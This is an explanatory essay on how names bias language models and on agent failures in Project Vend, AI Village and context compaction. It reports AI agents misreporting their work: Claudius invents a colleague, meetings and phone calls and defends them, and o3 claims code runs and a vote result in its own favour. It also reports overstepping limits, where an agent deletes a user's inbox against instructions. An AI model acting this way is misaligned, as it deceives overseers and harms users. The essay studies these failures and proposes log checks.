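Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, studied what models infer from a name about where someone comes from. They gave four open-weight models 900 first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and asked for suggestions about food, clothing, rituals and traditions. The name was the only information about the user in each prompt. A model judge checked whether each reply favoured a particular culture. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 300 replies.

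The models favoured some cultures even without a name, most often Japan's and India's. Pawar and colleagues subtracted this default:

adjusted bias = share of replies favouring a culture with the name − share without it

With Korean and Russian names, Llama 3.1 favoured the matching culture by about 40 to 50 percentage points more than with no name. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names sometimes made suggestions from the matching culture rarer. Pawar and colleagues think the models may have learned only weak links between these names and their cultures. A limited test of GPT-4o mini, a closed model, gave similar results for countries such as Japan, Korea and India.

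The effect also depends on the question. On average, names raised the bias in answers about clothing from 0.071 to 0.121, an increase of about 70%. Models were especially likely to presume a culture when the question contained the word "tradition". Most names had little effect, and a small group accounted for much of the total.

Many names are used in several countries, and models tend to associate each with one of them. For Jun, the bias was 19.5% towards Japan, 10.1% towards China and 2.8% towards the Philippines. For Maria, it was 11.5% towards Mexico and 9.0% towards Italy, but only 0.8% towards Portugal. A Portuguese user called Maria is therefore more likely to get Mexican suggestions than Portuguese ones. These figures are approximate because the study treats each country as having a single culture.

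Some users will welcome suggestions that suit their background, and a name is a legitimate clue to it. But Jun may have grown up in Chicago, and a person who meets him would usually notice other clues. Pawar and colleagues want models to make their assumptions clear so that users can correct them. A correction also helps with consistency, because once "Jun is from Chicago" is in memory, the model has better evidence than his name to use in later replies, if the software retrieves it.

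### Different signs of the same group

Researchers often use names to stand in for groups. They may conclude that a model treats Black and White users differently if it gives different advice to Tyrone and Brett. Two 2026 studies suggest that this conclusion depends heavily on the use of names.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) ran 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender. They indicated the user's race or gender through a first name in a memory entry, an explicit entry such as "User is a Black male", or earlier conversations with people of that race or gender. For race, they also rewrote the requests in African American Vernacular English.

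In eight of the nine combinations tested (three models, each on the three kinds of advice), at least two of the cues gave clearly opposite results about whether Black or White users got the more favourable answers. A researcher who relied on a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

Names rarely went against the majority. They also produced almost no average difference between Black and White users, possibly because the models often didn't connect the names with a race. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. Given names typical of Black Americans, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" in 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 in 5% to 11%. When the memory entry stated the race, both models identified it correctly more than 99% of the time. Names can also suggest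 social class, so even a clear difference in results between two names may not be due to race.

In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues across seven models. They tested for differences by age, gender and race on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. A name in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, led to significant differences in one comparison. There were significant differences in 20 when users stated their group in their own message, and in nine with real conversation histories, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most natural cue. People seldom state their race before asking what salary to request, so the results with explicit statements probably exaggerate the differences in ordinary use.

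These findings are a serious problem for measuring discrimination but matter less for checking whether an agent is sticking to its record. If replacing Tyrone with Brett changes the salary advice, the agent has used something irrelevant, whether the name suggested race, class or a particular celebrity.

### When the name belongs to an agent

The four studies of stored or stated names above are about users' names, and together they cover more than 25 million prompts or replies. There is much less evidence on the names of agents and the characters they play. Yuriko's remark is a single anecdote, and the rest comes mainly from a party game, a group chat and a study of role-played characters.

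The party game is Mini-Mafia, a short version of Mafia that Costa and Vicente (2025) designed in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*. The four players are a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. At night the mafioso eliminates a villager, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The town wins if they arrest the mafioso. The remaining villager usually has to choose between two players who accuse each other.

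Ten models played 14,000 games, always under the names Alice, Bob, Charlie and Diana, with roles drawn at random. These are the shares of games that each name won across all roles:

| Name | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Bob | 55.96% |
| Alice | 55.55% |
| Charlie | 54.16% |
| Diana | 53.76% |

(The rates are above 50% because two of the three survivors are on the town's side, and the town won about 65% of games.)

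The gap between Bob and Diana is 2.20 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.68, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Costa and Vicente also report a mild advantage for male names, but at 0.4 points it is well within the statistical noise.

They describe the outcome of a game with a formula, to which a name adds one term:

logit(p) = v × (m − d) + βₙ

Here *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The mafioso's skill at deceiving is *m*, the detective's skill at getting the truth across is *d*, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. The last term, βₙ, is the advantage a mafioso gets from the name *n*. Suppose Bob's β is 0.1. A mafioso who would otherwise win 35.4% of games, the average in the experiment, would win 37.7% as Bob. By comparison, speaking last raised the mafioso's win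 rate by about six points.

Costa and Vicente interpret β as trust: a player with a trusted name is harder to vote out. That is plausible, but the table combines wins in every role, so it doesn't isolate the mafioso's advantage. Alice and Bob are also the standard characters in cryptography textbooks, and their names come first alphabetically, which could matter if the prompts list the players in that order. Costa and Vicente cite a game in which Claude Sonnet 4, playing a villager, voted against a detective named Diana as an example of name bias. But Claude Sonnet 4 was right only 50.6% of the time as a villager, so it would have made many such mistakes whatever the detective's name.

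Giving agents an explicit group identity instead of a name can also change how other agents respond to them. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, assigned agents identities such as "woman" or "Asian" and had them argue from prepared opening statements. On average, other agents came round to the view of the most trusted identity 6.7 percentage points more often than to that of the least trusted. The agents' readiness to keep their own view differed by 4.7 points. Men and White people tended to be among the least trusted, so familiar prejudices are an unreliable guide to these effects. The figures aren't directly comparable with those from Mini-Mafia, which measure wins.

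*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) tested the effect of models' real names in the group chat, where seven models discussed a project, such as a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The agents had neutral labels such as Agent-A in 21 runs and the real names of their models, such as LLaMA 4 Maverick, in another 21. Two model judges coded every message for five types of behaviour, including leading and agreeing. El Kandoussi used these codes to build a behavioural profile of each agent and measured how similar the profiles were.

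The average cosine similarity rose from 0.56 with neutral labels to 0.77 with real model names, not far below the 0.85 for a group of copies of a single model. All the agents shifted towards technical messages and led and agreed less. Perhaps the names prompted them to write as AI systems typically do in the training text, but the experiment can't confirm this. A label like GPT-OSS 120B reveals the brand, model family and size all at once. El Kandoussi also didn't give any model another model's name. If a LLaMA model labelled GPT-OSS started to behave like GPT-OSS, that would be much stronger evidence that the name brings in traits.

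It is also unclear whether the convergence did any harm, as the study measured behaviour and not the quality of the plans.

When a model plays a character, a name may work better than an explicit demographic description. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked five open models to play people from 15 demographic groups. Some prompts gave only a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", while others specified "a Hispanic woman". The surnames led to less stereotyped self-descriptions and to survey answers closer to those of real people in the group.

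However, models may not infer the race that researchers intend a surname to signal. Lee, for example, is common among Korean, Chinese, Black and White Americans. If a model infers that Ms. Lee is White, her self-description will contain few Asian stereotypes for that reason alone. The improvement on survey questions suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Still, Tonneau and colleagues found that models often failed to infer race from first names, so anyone who uses surnames this way should check what the model infers from them.

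### Remedies

Yuriko would have been less likely to say that her neighbour wrote *Wealth of Nations* if the context had included his real occupation. The most direct remedy is therefore a profile of each person, which the software adds to the context whenever that person's name appears.

The profile should contain facts about the individual, such as a job, a home town and favourite foods. Lutz and colleagues found that stating only a character's demographic group can make the problem worse. A profile also can't cover everything. If Adam's profile gives his job but not his politics, the model may still make him a supporter of free trade because of his name. Even relevant facts may not override a name, since the agents in the experiment with room names had such facts and often followed the name anyway.

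People who build simulations can also avoid famous names. They could use the recall prompt in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* to ask the model which real people have a given name, and choose another if the answer includes someone well known. This wouldn't remove associations with sex or nationality, but it would have ruled out the name Adam Smith.

Randomising names works well in experiments. If every role gets each name equally often, Bob's advantage doesn't systematically favour one model or side, and the name effects largely cancel out in the averages, though they remain in each individual game. Randomisation doesn't help a user, who has only one name and wants good advice every time.

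Neutral labels go further, and El Kandoussi recommends them for teams of different models, which are mixed to get different behaviour. They are less suitable for a town like Smallville, whose residents have to introduce themselves and gossip about one another. Removing names can also discard useful information. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* tested labelling every room "Other". Open-weight models then stuck to their original choice in 65% of runs, down from 75% with the unchanged prompt, and closed models did so in 73%, down from 77%.

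Software could keep a user's name out of the context until a task requires it. An agent booking Ruth's flight to Lisbon needs her name to buy the ticket, but not to choose the flight or the seat.

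## Claudius, a shopkeeping agent, and the colleague it invented

In March 2025, Claudius, an agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, reported a conversation with a colleague who didn't exist. Within a day, it had also claimed to have visited the Simpsons' house, and it had made a note of a meeting that never took place.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's office, made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic ran it for about a month with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers.

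### What Claudius had to work with

Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and asking Andon Labs to restock the fridge. This tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesalers. Because the shop's full history would have been too long for the context window, Claudius kept notes on things like its balance and expected cash flow.

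Claudius's instructions stated that it was "a digital agent" and that humans at Andon Labs could do physical work for an hourly fee. The part that Anthropic published gives Andon Labs' email address but doesn't name any of its staff. It also describes Claudius in ways that would suit a person, as someone who owns a vending machine and has a home office at a street address.

Before Claudius invented Sarah, it had for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up on the payment app Venmo.

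### From Sarah to the blue blazer

On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius reported that it had discussed restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. An Andon Labs employee pointed out that there was no such person. Claudius didn't retract its claim, and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

In *What Is Claude?*, the New Yorker journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus quotes more of the dispute. Claudius complained to Andon Labs about an employee's unprofessional tone and said it had phoned the main office about this. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replied that Claudius had hallucinated the call and that "we don't have a main office even". Claudius then said it had been to the office in person, at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*. In Anthropic's account, Claudius said it had gone there to sign its first contract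 with Andon Labs.

The next morning, Claudius announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When Anthropic employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to the company's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security, where it had supposedly learned that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a person. Claudius gave the employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

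### How one invention led to the next

Claudius did send a message mentioning Sarah, but the conversation it described never took place. The next context contained a line about that conversation and nothing to mark it as invented.

The employee's correction then added a second, conflicting line to the context. The model could have admitted the error, but it defended the claim. Perhaps it did so because the context read like a dispute between a shop owner and a supplier, where people seldom accept that they imagined their contact and are more likely to mention a phone call or a meeting. Anthropic did not test this explanation, but it fits the order of events, in which each new claim supported an earlier one that someone had challenged.

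It may also explain why Claudius began to write as a human. In terms of Bayes' rule, suppose the instruction about being a digital agent set the odds that the shopkeeper was a person at 1 to 1,000. Suppose also that phoning an office, visiting it and signing a contract there are each 20 times as common in texts about human shopkeepers as in texts about digital ones. If the model treated the three claims as independent evidence, the odds would become

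1/1,000 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8

or 8 to 1 in favour of a person. The numbers are invented, but they show how a few claims could outweigh a clear instruction. The mistake is to count the claims as evidence at all, since Claudius had produced every one of them itself.

The note about the security meeting was also made up, but it helped to end the episode by reconciling Claudius's instruction that it was a digital agent with a day of messages in which it had claimed to be a person. Claudius then behaved normally again. Someone who looked only at how it ran the shop on 2 April would have found nothing wrong, even though its record now contained a meeting that hadn't happened.

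Another explanation is that the model may have taken the date as a cue to behave oddly, since the strangest day of the shop's roughly month-long run was 1 April. This would account for the blazer better than for Sarah, who appeared the afternoon before, although if the software gave Claudius the time in UTC, April began at five in the afternoon in San Francisco. Anthropic says that no part of the episode was a joke and that it doesn't know what set it off. It does mention that parts of the setup were deceptive, such as telling Claudius it was using email when it was using Slack, and that Claudius had discovered some of the deception.

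### Why "Sarah"?

The published instructions didn't name a contact at Andon Labs, so a model writing about one had to supply a name. Models tend to choose such names from a small set.

*The Ghost Couple* measured this by asking several models for a fictional expert 30 times each. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, named the expert Elena Vasquez in 66% of its replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%. When the researchers asked Claude models for two experts, Elena Vasquez often appeared with a Marcus Chen.

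The paper says that such pairs occur together far more often than chance would predict. This is doubtful for Claude Sonnet 4. When asked for two experts, it included Elena in 60% of its replies and Marcus in 30%. If it chose the names independently, they would appear together in 18% of replies, and they actually did so in 23%. The evidence is stronger across all nine Claude versions, where the names appeared together in about 26 of 270 replies, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

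Some of these invented people appear in real records. On Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, the researchers found 1,655 papers from nonexistent journals. Most were registered in spring 2026 and backdated. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found the same narrowness in fiction. They asked four models to write a story, giving each model five versions of the request 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse". More than half included a lighthouse. The name Elias appeared about 900 times as often as in a collection of recent novels.

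One of the four models belongs to the OLMo family, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. The 11 words were rare in the web text and books used in the model's initial training, but more common in the stories used later to shape its behaviour. The share of stories containing one of the words was 3.0% in the data the model learned to imitate, 8.0% in preference data, where it learns which of two replies is better, and 10.9% in reinforcement learning data, where it learns from scores.

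Even so, only about 4% of all the stories in this later training had any of the words, which is a long way from 88.3%. Preference training could close such a gap because it can magnify small advantages. In a standard version, the ideal result is

odds after = odds before × exp(Δr / β)

where Δr is how much better one kind of reply scores than another, and β controls how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose 4% of a model's stories contain one of the words before this training. With Δr = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 148 and the share rises to 86%. These values are made up, and Hamilton and Mimno leave the mechanism open. They suggest that models may learn to prefer lighthouse stories as a safe choice, because many of the other stories contain adult content or copyrighted characters.

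Sarah may have been one of these defaults, but this is an inference that Anthropic did not test. *The Ghost Couple* cites Michael Wagner, who noticed in 2025 that Claude kept producing a "Dr. Sarah Chen" in professional examples. The paper's tests did not include Claude Sonnet 3.7, though, and in the Claude models they did include, Sarah Chen never appeared in more than 13% of replies. Sarah is also a very common name among American women of working age, so a model that copied real name frequencies would sometimes choose it too.

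Anyone with the saved context could check whether "Sarah" was a default name by rerunning the model many times from just before it first mentioned her. If most of the contacts it invented were called Sarah, the name was a default. The same test would work for 742 Evergreen Terrace, which is probably one of the best-known house addresses in American writing. In both cases the model would have chosen a name or address to fill a gap, whereas Yuriko's remark about *Wealth of Nations* started with a given name and added invented traits.

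### The shop's second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a larger business, with machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a database of customers, suppliers and orders, and could always see what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links and set itself reminders.

Several of these changes let the model look up information it previously had to produce from memory. With a payment link, for instance, Claudius has less reason to write out an account name and get it wrong. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request, and counts this among the most effective changes. Prices rose and promised waits grew longer, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a loss became rare.

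It is less clear whether Claudius invented fewer events, because Anthropic didn't count them. The report doesn't describe another invented colleague like Sarah, but it does show that false events could still enter the record from outside. During a vote on the name of a new chief executive agent, an employee alleged that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive.

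The agent that eventually got the job, Seymour Cash, ran on the same model as Claudius and wasn't much of a check on it. In one message, it gave the quarterly target as $15,000 and revenue so far as $2,649.20, but put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents exchanged increasingly grand messages, including one about an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". A second agent can easily confirm a false claim if its only evidence is what the first agent wrote.

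A later shopkeeping agent had a different kind of memory problem. In August 2026, Luna, which managed a store in San Francisco, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the relevant policy, which it had written itself, and needed a reminder (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). A person who knew the rule could correct this omission.

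### Actions that models claim to have taken

Other models besides Claudius have reported doing things they never did. In 2025, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code. It often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, it gave the user a large number and said that a program had confirmed it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by three, o3 defended its made-up claim with another, as Claudius had. It blamed a copying error and said that the real prime was lost.

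Transluce suggested that missing history might be part of the cause. The software discarded o3's reasoning after each turn, so when a user asked how it had found a number, the context contained no answer. The model had to guess, and running a program was a plausible guess because that is how people usually find large primes.

Long-running agents have more chances to do this. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI Village, a project in which agents with their own computers share a group chat and pursue goals such as reducing poverty. One of these agents, Claude Sonnet 3.7 (also the model behind Claudius), reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up pages for its online store. A fan pointed out that none of this had happened.

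In another case, several Claude agents promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. The charity Heifer International replied to two of them and declined both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was falsely writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus wrote this even though its notes, which the software included in every prompt, recorded the rejection it had received alongside Sonnet's claim.

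In the Village, when OpenAI's o3 lacked some piece of information, it often made up a placeholder, such as a username, and later treated it as real. Tekofsky thinks this happens when the software compresses the agent's memory and loses the fact that the placeholder was made up.

Newer models do this less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April of that year, includes tests of whether the model invents inputs it doesn't have. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results, the model passed 84.8% of the tests in which it lacked a necessary capability, such as database access. The best earlier Claude model passed 61.8%. When some of the context was missing, the pass rate was 93.8%, up from 80.8%. Earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and result, while Mythos Preview reported that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

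A failure rate of 15.2% would still be high for an agent that runs for weeks. Over ten independent situations of this kind, the chance of at least one invention would be 1 − 0.848¹⁰, or about 81%. Ordinary work is less likely to provoke inventions than a test designed to do so, but a single invented colleague, Sarah, was enough to start the Claudius episode.

Reports on completed work have improved too. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5 lists a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic found its later model Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

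### Matching claims to a log

An agent's claims about its past are easier to check than most of what it writes, because the software that runs it can log every message and tool call. The check has to use that log, since an agent can write false claims into its own notes. Claudius's notes described a meeting with security that never took place.

To run the check, you go through the agent's messages and notes and pick out each statement about a past event. You record who did what, with whom and when, and then search the log for a matching entry. For Claudius, the main claims would come out like this:

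| Claim | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It talked to Sarah about restocking | Messages and Andon Labs' staff list | No such person |
| It phoned the main office | List of tools | No phone tool |
| It signed a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace | List of tools | No way to travel |
| Security told it about an April Fool's joke | Messages | No such meeting |

Two of these don't require a search, because Claudius had no tool that could have produced the event. The same reasoning would have ruled out o3's program. For a missing entry to show that an action didn't happen, the log must capture everything the agent can do. This is true for most software agents but not for the people they deal with. If Claudius had claimed that two customers talked about prices over lunch, its log couldn't have shown whether they did.

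An agent therefore needs to check some claims against an outside record. When people in AI Village asked for the result of a vote on whether o3 should remain leader, o3 made up a result in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the actual votes and found that 9 of 13 were against o3. Claudius could also have checked the votes before it announced that Mihir had won.

Someone also has to compare any entry found with the agent's claim about it. A search for contact with Heifer International would turn up two real replies, so checking only that the charity had responded would pass the claim that it had validated the tool. Companies can use a model judge for this comparison, but if invented claims are rare, most of the claims it flags may be true. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 claims, of which 20 are invented, and the judge flags 90% of the invented claims and 5% of the true ones. It would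 flag 18 invented claims and 49 true ones, so only 27% of its flags would be right.

Exact matching can reduce this problem. If the agent has to attach the log number of the relevant email or tool call to each claim, the software can reject nonexistent numbers without asking a model, and the judge only has to compare the claim with one entry. Running the check before a message goes out also helps. If the software had looked for Sarah's messages then, it could have kept the claim out of the transcript, and Claudius would not have had an invented conversation to defend.

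## Instructions lost when a long history is summarised

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, started deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to check with her before acting on her email. By Yue's account, the large inbox triggered compaction, which summarises the agent's history, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost. The agent kept deleting emails after she sent messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it.

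The lost instruction can explain why the agent began deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it to stop. Her stop messages were new, so no summary had removed them. The agent software may have held them back until the model finished its turn. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop shared by most popular coding agents, in which the software accepts a user's message, lets the model make any number of tool calls, and accepts the next message only after the model replies without calling a tool. In such a loop, the model would not receive "stop" until the deleting was over. If OpenClaw did pass Yue's messages on at once, the model acted against instructions in its own context, and a better summary would not have helped.

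### How compaction works

Software compacts the context when

length(c) ≥ α × L

where *c* is the context, *L* is the size of the context window and α is a fraction that the developer chooses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual value of α at 90–95%, so an agent with a window of a million tokens would compact at 900,000 or a little later.

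The software then asks the model to summarise everything so far and starts a new context with the agent's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. The full history may stay on disk, but the model no longer sees it.

Developers use different prompts to request a summary. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help the model continue, such as the current state and the next steps. OpenClaw uses a prompt from a coding agent called Pi, and that prompt has a separate heading for "Constraints & Preferences". *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both prompts. If Yue's agent used this version of the Pi prompt, the model was explicitly asked to keep instructions like hers.

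In tests by Wang and colleagues, a history of 100,000 tokens was on average 182 times as long as its summary. A longer history hardly lengthened the summary. With the Pi prompt, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b summarised a history of 10,000 tokens in 533 tokens and one of 100,000 tokens in 631.

When the context fills up again, the model summarises a text that begins with its previous summary:

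- s₁ = summarise(h₁)
- s₂ = summarise(s₁ + h₂)
- s₃ = summarise(s₂ + h₃)

Let h₁ be the history up to the first compaction, h₂ what happened between the first and the second, and so on. If a user states a rule in h₁ and the summary s₁ omits it, s₂ can't include it unless the user repeats the rule or the agent finds it in a file.

The software could avoid this by summarising the full history afresh each time, but that is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for Claude Fable 5, which costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary costs 0.8 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $13, and writing the summary takes about 26 minutes. Doing this only at each compaction would cost less than doing it before every reply, but by the second compaction the full history may no longer fit in the context window.

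### High scores and missing rules

In October 2026, Salle and colleagues reported how compaction affects agents on long tasks. They ran every agent in OpenCode, an open-source program for coding agents, so that differences between programs couldn't affect the results. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex, whose window is 400,000 tokens. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it compacted too rarely for its results to be very informative.

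The tasks came from three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to reproduce a published machine learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program from its executable file and documentation. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model.

Salle and colleagues set the software to compact the context at lengths ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have long context windows, barely changed across settings. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on PaperBench when it compacted often, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards, but its ProgramBench scores stayed flat. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

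They also compared five ways of compacting. The baseline was an ordinary summary by the model doing the task. The others deleted old tool outputs, saved a copy of the full history to a file, removed the model's earlier reasoning before the summary, or had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. None clearly beat the baseline, and some did worse. With Haiku's summaries, GPT-5.4 fell from 0.59 to 0.43 on PaperBench and GPT-5.3-Codex from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as with its own. The samples were small, with two runs per task and setting.

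Judged by these scores, compaction is close to harmless for a model with a long window. But ProgramBench also has three rules against cheating, which the agent reads once, in the user's first message. It must not copy the original program's source or binary, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues had a model judge check whether each summary still contained these rules. The first summary in a run lacked 0.92 of the three on average, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The models differed greatly:

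| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The true losses may be slightly higher, because when a person checked 110 of the summaries, most of their disagreements with the judge were cases in which the judge had counted a missing rule as present. All these models date from early 2026, and newer ones may keep more rules.

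Benchmarks like these suit compaction because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its work on disk. Real users add instructions as they go, so Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions from the SWE-chat dataset and had a model extract the 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of process instructions, which describe how to work, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X". A judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5%, but also found that feature requirements were dropped least often.

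Wang and colleagues had found much heavier losses in August. They wrote 15 rules, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted each into the first user message of long histories of chat, tool use and web research. On average, 17% of the rules survived compaction.

This average covers results from 0% to 98%. It rises to about 23% without two methods that don't use a model to summarise and kept almost nothing. One of them keeps only the last five turns, so it could not keep a rule from the first turn. The type of history mattered too. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with the Pi prompt, kept 98% of the rules in web research but 6.7% in chat. Each chat history in the main test joined about 128 separate conversations, so there was some reason to treat a rule from the first one as out of date, although the rule began with "For the rest of this session".

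Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that real people wrote in software bug reports and requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of these, compared with 81% in the SWE-chat sessions. The difference may come from the models, because this test used open-weight ones, while the SWE-chat sessions came from Anthropic's Claude Code.

### Why prohibitions suffer most

A 600-token summary has room for three short rules, so lack of space does not explain why the rules were lost. Tirmazi and colleagues show when space does run out. They compare compaction to a problem with two people, Alice, who represents the model that writes the summary, and Bob, who represents the model that later reads it. Alice knows the history and can send Bob a single message. Bob must then answer a question that Alice had not seen when she wrote it.

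Their main theorem is that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would keep Bob's errors below that rate. Computer scientists call this length the one-way communication complexity and have already calculated it for many kinds of question. The proof is short because both problems consist of the same two steps, turning the history into a message and then using the message to answer a question.

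Suppose, for example, that an agent has listed the 1,000 software packages a project uses, out of a million that exist, and that someone may later ask about any package. To get every answer right, the summary has to identify the exact set. This takes at least

N × log₂(U / N) = 1,000 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 10,000 bits

where *N* is the number of packages on the list and *U* the number that exist. No choice of wording can get below this limit, and real summaries do far worse. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and told it that they would only ask whether a given item was among them. The answers based on its summary were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such lists, made far fewer errors at the same size.

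These limits matter when an agent has to track which of several hundred emails it has read. They can't explain why the model left "wait for my approval" out of its summary, since the instruction takes up only a few tokens and would have fit.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. An agent rebuilding a program needs to know which parts are unfinished, but it can keep working without knowing that it must not use the internet. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people describe progress by listing what is done and what comes next, and that such a list can seem complete without any prohibitions. In one of the paper's scenarios, the summary kept the goal of restoring a failed service and the fact that an older version was available, but left out the need to wait for the release owner's approval.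 The agent then installed the older version without waiting for approval.

Prohibitions also leave fewer traces in the history than requests do. An agent asked for a search box writes code for it, tests it and mentions it repeatedly, but if the agent is told not to touch the billing code and obeys, that code may never come up again. The constraints from real software projects give some support to this explanation. All of them were in the first message, yet keeping only the last five turns still preserved 17.5% of them, because some agents had repeated the constraint as they worked.

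Older instructions are also more likely to be lost, and people tend to give standing instructions at the start. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues think this is because the request for a summary comes at the end, so later rules are closer to it.

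There is better evidence for a difference between instructions about what to build and instructions about how to behave than for negatively worded instructions being especially easy to lose. In SWE-chat, instructions like "pause for review between phases" were about as easy to lose as prohibitions like "don't touch X", and the two judges disagreed on which kind was lost more often. Yue's instruction combined the two, telling the agent how to work and forbidding it to act until she agreed.

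### Several summaries in a row

Suppose Ruth tells her travel agent to ask before spending more than €300, and each summary has a 64% chance of keeping the instruction, which is roughly the rate for process instructions in SWE-chat. The chance that it is still there after three summaries is

0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.26

This assumes that the chance is the same each time, whatever happened before, and that Ruth never repeats the instruction.

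The ProgramBench results suggest that later summaries lose rules at a lower rate than the first. The first summary kept 2.08 of the three rules, or 69%. At that rate, the tenth would keep 0.69¹⁰, or about 2%, of the rules and lack 2.9 of them. In fact the tenth lacked 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. A rule that gets into one summary is probably easier to copy into the next, because it is now in a short text, perhaps under its own heading. Some rules are also easier to keep than others, and these are more likely to survive the first summary.

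Even these figures may overstate the harm of repeated compaction for any one model. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped the most rules, and because it also compacted most often, its summaries probably make up a growing share of the later ones.

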